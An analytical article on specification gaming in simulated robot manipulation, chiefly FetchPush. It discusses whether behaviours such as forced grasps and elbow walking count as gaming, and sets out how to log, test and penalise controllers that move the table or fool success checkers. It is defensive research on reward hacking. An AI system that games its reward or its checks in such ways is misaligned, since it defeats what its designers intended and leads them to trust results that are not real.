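The forced grasp clearly defeated the experimenters' purpose if they meant to rule out grasping, though it is less certain that they did. Lehman and colleagues report that the experimenters expected clumsy pushing, but they could have made that wrong prediction without forbidding grasping. The better evidence is the statement about the experimenters' intent, which three of them put their names to.

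The forced grasp would have been an excellent result if the experimenters had wanted to find out how well the search copes with a broken gripper. Cully, Clune and colleagues were studying this kind of problem at the time. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), they damaged robots on purpose and had them find other ways to do their tasks. Antoine Cully also co-wrote the gripper paper.

In one set of tests, an eight-joint arm had to drop a ball into a bin after researchers had broken its joints in one of 14 ways. One joint, for instance, was stuck at 45 degrees, effectively a position lock on a physical robot. The arm usually found a working movement in less than 30 seconds and fewer than 10 attempts. No one would call working around a stuck joint cheating, so a physical limit that researchers impose on purpose isn't automatically a rule.

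The arm with the stuck joint used its other joints to make up for the loss, while the forced grasp got the disabled joints themselves moving again. This difference doesn't make the forced grasp a violation. If a rescue robot's gripper had failed, its operators would be glad to see it force the fingers open against a piece of rubble and carry the rubble away.

The premise about elbow walking is better supported. For the map of gaits, Cully and colleagues rounded each foot's share of time on the ground to one of five values from 0 to 1. With six feet, this gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and the search filled about 13,000 of them. The combination with all six feet off the ground came from this numbering, not from a rule written to forbid something.

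Elbow walking also served the purpose of the map, which a damaged robot uses to find gaits that don't depend on the damaged part. When Cully and colleagues removed a leg, the gaits that still worked were among those that used that leg least. A gait that uses none of the feet could help if all of them were damaged. The research laboratory LORIA presented the odder gaits as part of the result. A video caption in its *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)* describes a range from classic gaits to "more unexpected forms of locomotion".

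Whether the search exploited a flaw doesn't clearly separate the forced grasp from elbow walking. Lehman and colleagues classify the forced grasp as unintended debugging, which suggests a flaw, but they don't identify a bug, and a motor that holds a finger closed with limited force could behave the same way on a real robot. Elbow walking passed its test only because the program ignored the start of each trial. That omission was reasonable, but a strict critic could object to it more easily than to anything known about the forced grasp.

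Lehman and colleagues don't apply this test consistently either. Their legitimate surprises include a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. The circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, it performed worse. If exploiting hardware quirks is legitimate in that case, it can't be what makes the forced grasp illegitimate. Lehman and colleagues do say that their cases fall only roughly into categories.

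The definition of specification gaming by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues has a similar difficulty with which behaviour the developers or users did not intend. Cully and colleagues didn't plan for a robot to walk on its elbows, and the gait did fill a cell, so on a loose reading elbow walking is specification gaming. The definition excludes it only if "did not intend" means that the behaviour conflicts with what the researchers wanted, not just that they didn't foresee it.

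On the stricter reading, the forced grasp is specification gaming if the experimenters disabled the gripper to prevent grasping, as Lehman and colleagues' wording implies. The case would be clearer in FetchPush, because Plappert and colleagues state that they locked the fingers to prevent grasping. An arm that forced its fingers open there and carried the block to the target would get full reward while breaking the designers' rule.

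## How to test that the scene stays as intended

A designer who assumes that a table will stay still can use a program to check whether it does. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes simulator exploits to incorrect assumptions, most likely about details that "simply never occurred to the designer". Making a written list of everything that should stay still forces the designer to consider each part of the scene at least once.

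### What to log in every episode

For FetchPush, the list could look like this:

| Assumption | What to log | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The table stays still | Largest displacement and largest turn | Above 5 mm or 1 degree |
| The robot's base stays still | Largest displacement and largest turn | Above 5 mm or 1 degree |
| The fingers stay closed | Largest opening of each finger | Above 2 mm |
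| The arm doesn't lean on the table | Contact force between arm and table | Above 50 N |

The limits are only examples. Fifty newtons is about half the force needed to slide a 20 kg table on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The largest displacement is

*D* = the maximum over all steps *t* of |*p*(*t*) − *p*(0)|

where *p*(*t*) is the element's position at simulator step *t*. The program has to track the maximum because a table can move and return before the final state. It needs the angle as well, because a table that turns about its own centre has a *D* of zero but still carries a block near its edge.

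The reference position *p*(0) should come from the model file, not from the start of each episode. In the UR5e push task, UniROS removes the cube and creates a new one at every reset, but the documentation doesn't mention resetting the table. If the table were loose, small shifts could add up over many episodes without any single episode looking suspicious.

The finger log should record the fingers' positions, not the commands sent to them. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task, known as success checkers. In RoboTwin 2.0, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, the checkers read the last command sent to the gripper. One counted a computer mouse as being on its stand while the fingers were still holding it 21 centimetres above. The same kind of check would miss a forced grasp, because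 the command stays at "closed" while the box pushes the fingers apart. Farama's FetchPush already reports both finger positions to the controller, so logging them takes almost no extra work.

The test should record contacts at every simulator step. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a can that an arm had correctly placed in a basket. The simulator wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket wall and pushed the can out, raising its speed from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 4-millisecond step. The paper's logging tool, SimuGuard, records every body and contact, which adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing to each step. At that rate, a 1,000-step FetchPush episode would take about 7.5 to 11.6 seconds longer. Storing only the largest values for a few elements should take much less computing.

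The measurements must also come from the trained controller's episodes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, finds that when researchers check whether a simulated hand sinks into an object, they check the reference movements the hand is supposed to copy, not the movements it makes after training.

Logs of whole episodes show many problems that success rates miss. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added such logs to two existing sets of tasks. On the table-top tasks, fifteen controllers succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, but 18 to 28% of their episodes broke at least one safety limit. In the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of successful episodes broke at least one. These figures combine eight kinds of limit, including 5 millimetres of movement for objects that aren't part of the task and 200 newtons for contact between the arm and furniture,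 so they don't show how often furniture moved. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used monitors that switch permanently to "violated" the first time a condition fails, and found violations in 6 to 21% of successful episodes.

Someone should also watch the highest-scoring episodes, because training makes the controller's behaviour more like them. In FetchPush, the highest-scoring episodes would be those that start with the block already close enough to the target. Ranking by how much closer the block gets per action would instead bring fast carries to the top.

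Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster and Better?* that recording video nearly doubled the time per RoboTwin episode, from 86.4 to 160.4 seconds. They plotted the paths of the object and the gripper instead, and watched videos only where a plot looked odd. They began with tasks on which a simplified, faster version of a controller had outscored the original, since simplifying a controller shouldn't make it more capable. In one of these tasks, the arm was supposed to drop a bottle into a bin but knocked the bottle off the table. The bottle rolled into the region that the checker accepted, so the episode counted as a success.

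### Two experiments with the table

Logs show that the table moved, but not whether the controller needed it to move. The designer can test this by removing the table's joint and rerunning the trained controller from the same starting arrangements. If success falls from 95% to about 9%, roughly the share of episodes that start close to the target, the controller was relying on a movable table. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to language in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* They tested a small controller that couldn't read instructions, and it scored at or near the best published results on a benchmark whose tasks come with written instructions.

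It's worth doing the re-run in two ways. Zhou and colleagues replay the recorded motor commands exactly, with one simulator setting changed, and also run new episodes in which the controller can react to the change. If a controller has learned both to carry and to push, it would push in new episodes on a static table, and its success rate might not fall. A replay of its old commands would fail, which would show that it had been carrying.

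The starting arrangements must be the same. Chen and colleagues found that in RoboTwin the same random seed could produce different clutter on the table, depending on how many episodes the program had already run.

Success can also fall for an unrelated reason. To stop objects flying out of containers, Zhou and colleagues limited how fast the simulator can separate overlapping bodies. On one basket task, a controller succeeded in 87.5% of episodes before the change and 50% of new episodes with the limit on. A designer who makes a table static should therefore also test a hand-written controller that pushes the block without touching the table. If that controller also gets worse, the change has affected more than the table's freedom to move.

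In the second experiment, the designer trains a new controller whose only reward is the distance it moves the table. If it succeeds, the table is movable, and the designer can read from the log how far it moved. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the table is fixed, because a longer or better search might have succeeded. The attempt should last at least as long as normal training, which for Plappert and colleagues was 4.75 million actions, or 95,000 episodes.

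A first test that takes less compute is to run random actions and check whether the table ever moves the 5 centimetres needed for HER to reinforce a carry. If this never happens in 300 random episodes, the true rate is probably below 1%. But a 1% rate would still mean 950 such episodes in 95,000, so the log should keep running throughout training.

The designer should repeat the tests after changing anything in the scene. galilai-group publishes a version of FetchPush in which the user can set the block's mass anywhere from 0.01 to 50 kg, but the only adjustable property of the table is its colour. If the friction coefficient of the table top is 0.5, pushing a 50 kg block drags on the table with up to 245 N. A loose 20 kg table with the block on it, standing on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, would start to slide at 206 N, so an ordinary push would move the table before the block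 slipped.

### Audits by language models

Language models can now do part of this work. Song and colleagues built SimAudit, which looks for mistakes in success checkers:

1. A language model reads the instruction and writes down what must be true for the task to be complete. It then reads the checker's code and writes down what the checker accepts.
2. It proposes up to four situations in which the two would disagree.
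3. It writes a short program that creates each situation in the simulator and runs the original checker.
4. A second model looks at pictures of the result, without seeing the code, and judges whether the robot has completed the task.

For a task about placing an object on a stand, one of the model's proposals was that the robot might push the stand along with the object. The model generated this proposal, which is similar to the table case, from only the instruction and the code.

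SimAudit proposed 568 situations across 142 tasks. The checker behaved as predicted in 183 of these situations, and 61 separate defects in 49 tasks remained after a review of the pictures. In 40 of the defects, the checker accepted an incomplete task, and in the other 21 it rejected a valid one. On average, the audit cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes per task.

Language models also write rewards, and they can leave out the same assumptions as human designers. *AnyTask* (2025) describes a system that generates robot tasks automatically. Its prompt for writing a reward includes the sentence "You can assume there will be a table" and gives the table's size. A sample reward gives 100 points for grasping the object and another 10,000 once the arm lifts it more than 0.3 metres. Such a prompt does little to make a model add a term for the table's movement.

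*RDA* (2026) adds a review step in which a language model examines what a robot has learned from a reward, then revises the reward. In one task, the robot was supposed to push a box with both hands but leaned on it with its torso and forearms. The model traced this to the reward for forward motion, which outweighed the reward for hand contact. The revised reward uses the smaller of the two hands' contact values instead of only their average, so one hand can't make up for the other. Such a review would be more likely to detect a moving table if the log included the table's position.

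### What recent controllers have exploited

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here reports a trained arm that carried an object by moving the table under it. In the nearest case, which Zhou and colleagues mention only as a possible false alarm, a robot's base pushes a basket of bread across the floor. SimuGuard flags motion that the robot didn't cause, so it filters out objects that the robot moves by pushing something else. Anyone using it to detect moved tables would have to turn this filter off.

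Controllers can also exploit fixed parts of the scene, such as walls. In *Push Smarter, Not Harder* (2025), a robot that was supposed to push boxes to a collection point often gathered them in a corner and then pushed them in groups along the walls. The researchers changed how the reward measured progress and added a penalty for distance travelled.

Other exploits depend on errors in the simulated physics. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists overlapping bodies, false impulses and contacts that stick when they should slide. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on training robot hands in simulation, gives unrealistic friction as the typical case.

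The most detailed recent evidence is about arms that moved objects the instruction didn't mention. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms with Robometer, a neural network that scores camera images against a written instruction. One arm was supposed to open the middle of three drawers. Training raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also added 10.9 points to the share of episodes in which it opened the upper drawer instead. On a physical arm, these failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

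Luo and colleagues explain this with a rule that would also apply to moving the table. An outcome becomes more common in training if its average reward is higher than the average for the outcomes it can replace, even if real success scores higher. Before training, Robometer gave wrong-drawer episodes an average of 0.61, successes 0.64 and all episodes together 0.32. In FetchPush, most early episodes score −50, so accidentally carrying the block to the target after 30 actions would score −30 and become more common.

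A designer can test the rule before training by labelling and scoring a batch of the initial controller's episodes. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 episodes for this, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The test is less reliable with HER, which can also reinforce table movements from failed episodes. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) notes that roboticists have hardly studied how far training can go before a learned score stops matching the task.

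### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Effect on carrying | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Static table | Makes it impossible | The arm can hit the table without consequences |
| Force limit | Makes it impossible if the limit is low enough | Weakens legitimate pushes |
| Ending the episode | Cuts the attempt short | Can reward the arm for moving the table |
| Penalty | Makes it less attractive | Needs a suitable rate |
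| Changed success test | Stops it counting as success | Can reject good attempts |

Making the table static is the simplest remedy and needs no tuning. A force limit has to be lower than the force that slides the table. The 200 N limit of Fan and colleagues would be too high for the 20 kg table, which slides at 98 N.

Ending the episode when the table moves is risky under FetchPush's sparse reward. An arm that moves the table on its fifth action scores −5, while a good push that takes 25 actions scores −25. The arm would learn to bump the table to stop losing points. To prevent this, the program has to subtract the remaining 45 points when it ends the episode.

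A changed success test could require *D* to stay below a limit. Success tests commonly have extra conditions. For example, ManiSkill's cube-stacking task also requires the upper cube to be at rest and out of the robot's grip. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a rule that gives no reward if any collision involves an object that isn't part of the task. But a limit that is too strict can hurt training. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward if any object outside the instruction moved more than 1 millimetre. The initial controller had moved another drawer farther than that in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. A designer should first measure how far the table moves in good episodes and set the limit above that.

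Luo and colleagues had more success with another repair. After each episode, their program puts the objects that the instruction doesn't mention back in their starting positions, makes new pictures and scores those. In the stacking task, this eliminated wrong-cube stacks, which training without the repair had increased from 20% to 69%. It wouldn't work if the arm moved the table to carry the block to the target, because moving only the table back would leave the block there.

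### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose carrying brings the block to the target after 10 actions and pushing takes 25. Without a penalty, carrying scores −10 and pushing −25. If the program charges *λ* points per metre of table movement and the table moves 0.15 metres, carrying scores

−10 − 0.15*λ*

Pushing is better when 10 + 0.15*λ* is greater than 25, so *λ* must be above 100 points per metre.

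| Charge per metre | Carrying | Pushing | Never reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −25 | −50 |
| 50 | −17.5 | −25 | −50 |
| 100 | −25 | −25 | −50 |
| 200 | −40 | −25 | −50 |
| 300 | −55 | −25 | −50 |

At a penalty of 200 points per metre, moving the table scores worse than pushing but still better than failing. An arm that hasn't yet learned to push will therefore keep moving the table until the penalty exceeds about 267 points per metre. HER could make the habit harder to unlearn.

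The arm can also reduce its total penalty by moving the table less. With the 5-centimetre tolerance, moving it just over 0.10 metres is enough. Even if this still took 10 actions, the penalty would have to be about 150 per metre to deter it. In general, the penalty per metre has to exceed the number of actions saved divided by the metres moved. If a 1-centimetre nudge saves two actions, the arm gains from it until the penalty reaches 200 per metre.

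Discounting lowers the break-even penalty. If each reward counts for 2% less than the one before, and the table moves steadily during the first 10 actions, the break-even penalty falls from 100 to about 78.

Penalizing only increases in *D* avoids two problems. If the program penalizes the table's final displacement, an arm can avoid the penalty by moving the table back. If it penalizes the sum of all movements, jitter of 0.1 millimetres at each of the 1,000 steps adds up to the same penalty as a 10-centimetre move. When only increases are penalized, the controller should receive the table's position as an input, since otherwise it has no information about how much of the penalty has already been applied.

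### A static table can hide a violent arm

If the table is made static, the arm may learn to slam into it or lean on it in ways that would slide or break a real table. FetchPush's score rewards speed and doesn't penalize force, so it doesn't discourage this. If the arm pushes sideways on the static table with 200 N, the table's displacement stays at zero, but a real 20 kg table on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 would move 5 centimetres in about 0.14 seconds.

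Limiting or penalising contact force as well solves this. A sideways push of 98 N or less wouldn't slide that table even if it were free to move. Fragile surfaces may need a lower limit. With a static table, the force log then shows whether the arm pushed too hard, as the displacement log does for a loose table.

Fan and colleagues give some evidence that training can improve this kind of behaviour. They trained a controller further on episodes labelled by their safety limits, and the share of its episodes that stayed within all limits rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. These limits cover more than contact force. They also measure how badly an episode breaks a limit, because a pass-or-fail label treats a contact of 201 N the same as one of 500 N. A penalty that grows with the excess force also distinguishes the two.

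Penalties based on peak force are unreliable because peak force depends on the simulator. When Zhou and colleagues placed the same can at 300 positions inside the same basket, it was thrown out in 91% of cases in one simulator and 5% in another. A false contact like this could lead to a large penalty even when the arm moves gently. Averaging the force over a whole action reduces the problem but can make a real blow look small. If a 1 kg gripper moving at 1.25 metres per second stops within one 0.002-second step, the average force is 625 N over that step but only about 31 N over the whole 0.04-second action. The log should therefore include both the peak and the whole-action average, so that someone can check the video when they differ widely.

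*ConCent* (2026) restricts contact in another way, by extracting the sequence of contacts from one real demonstration and training the simulated controller to follow it. If the demonstrator never leans on the table, a controller that keeps to the same contacts can't lean on it either. But the controller also can't discover a harmless method that the demonstrator didn't use.
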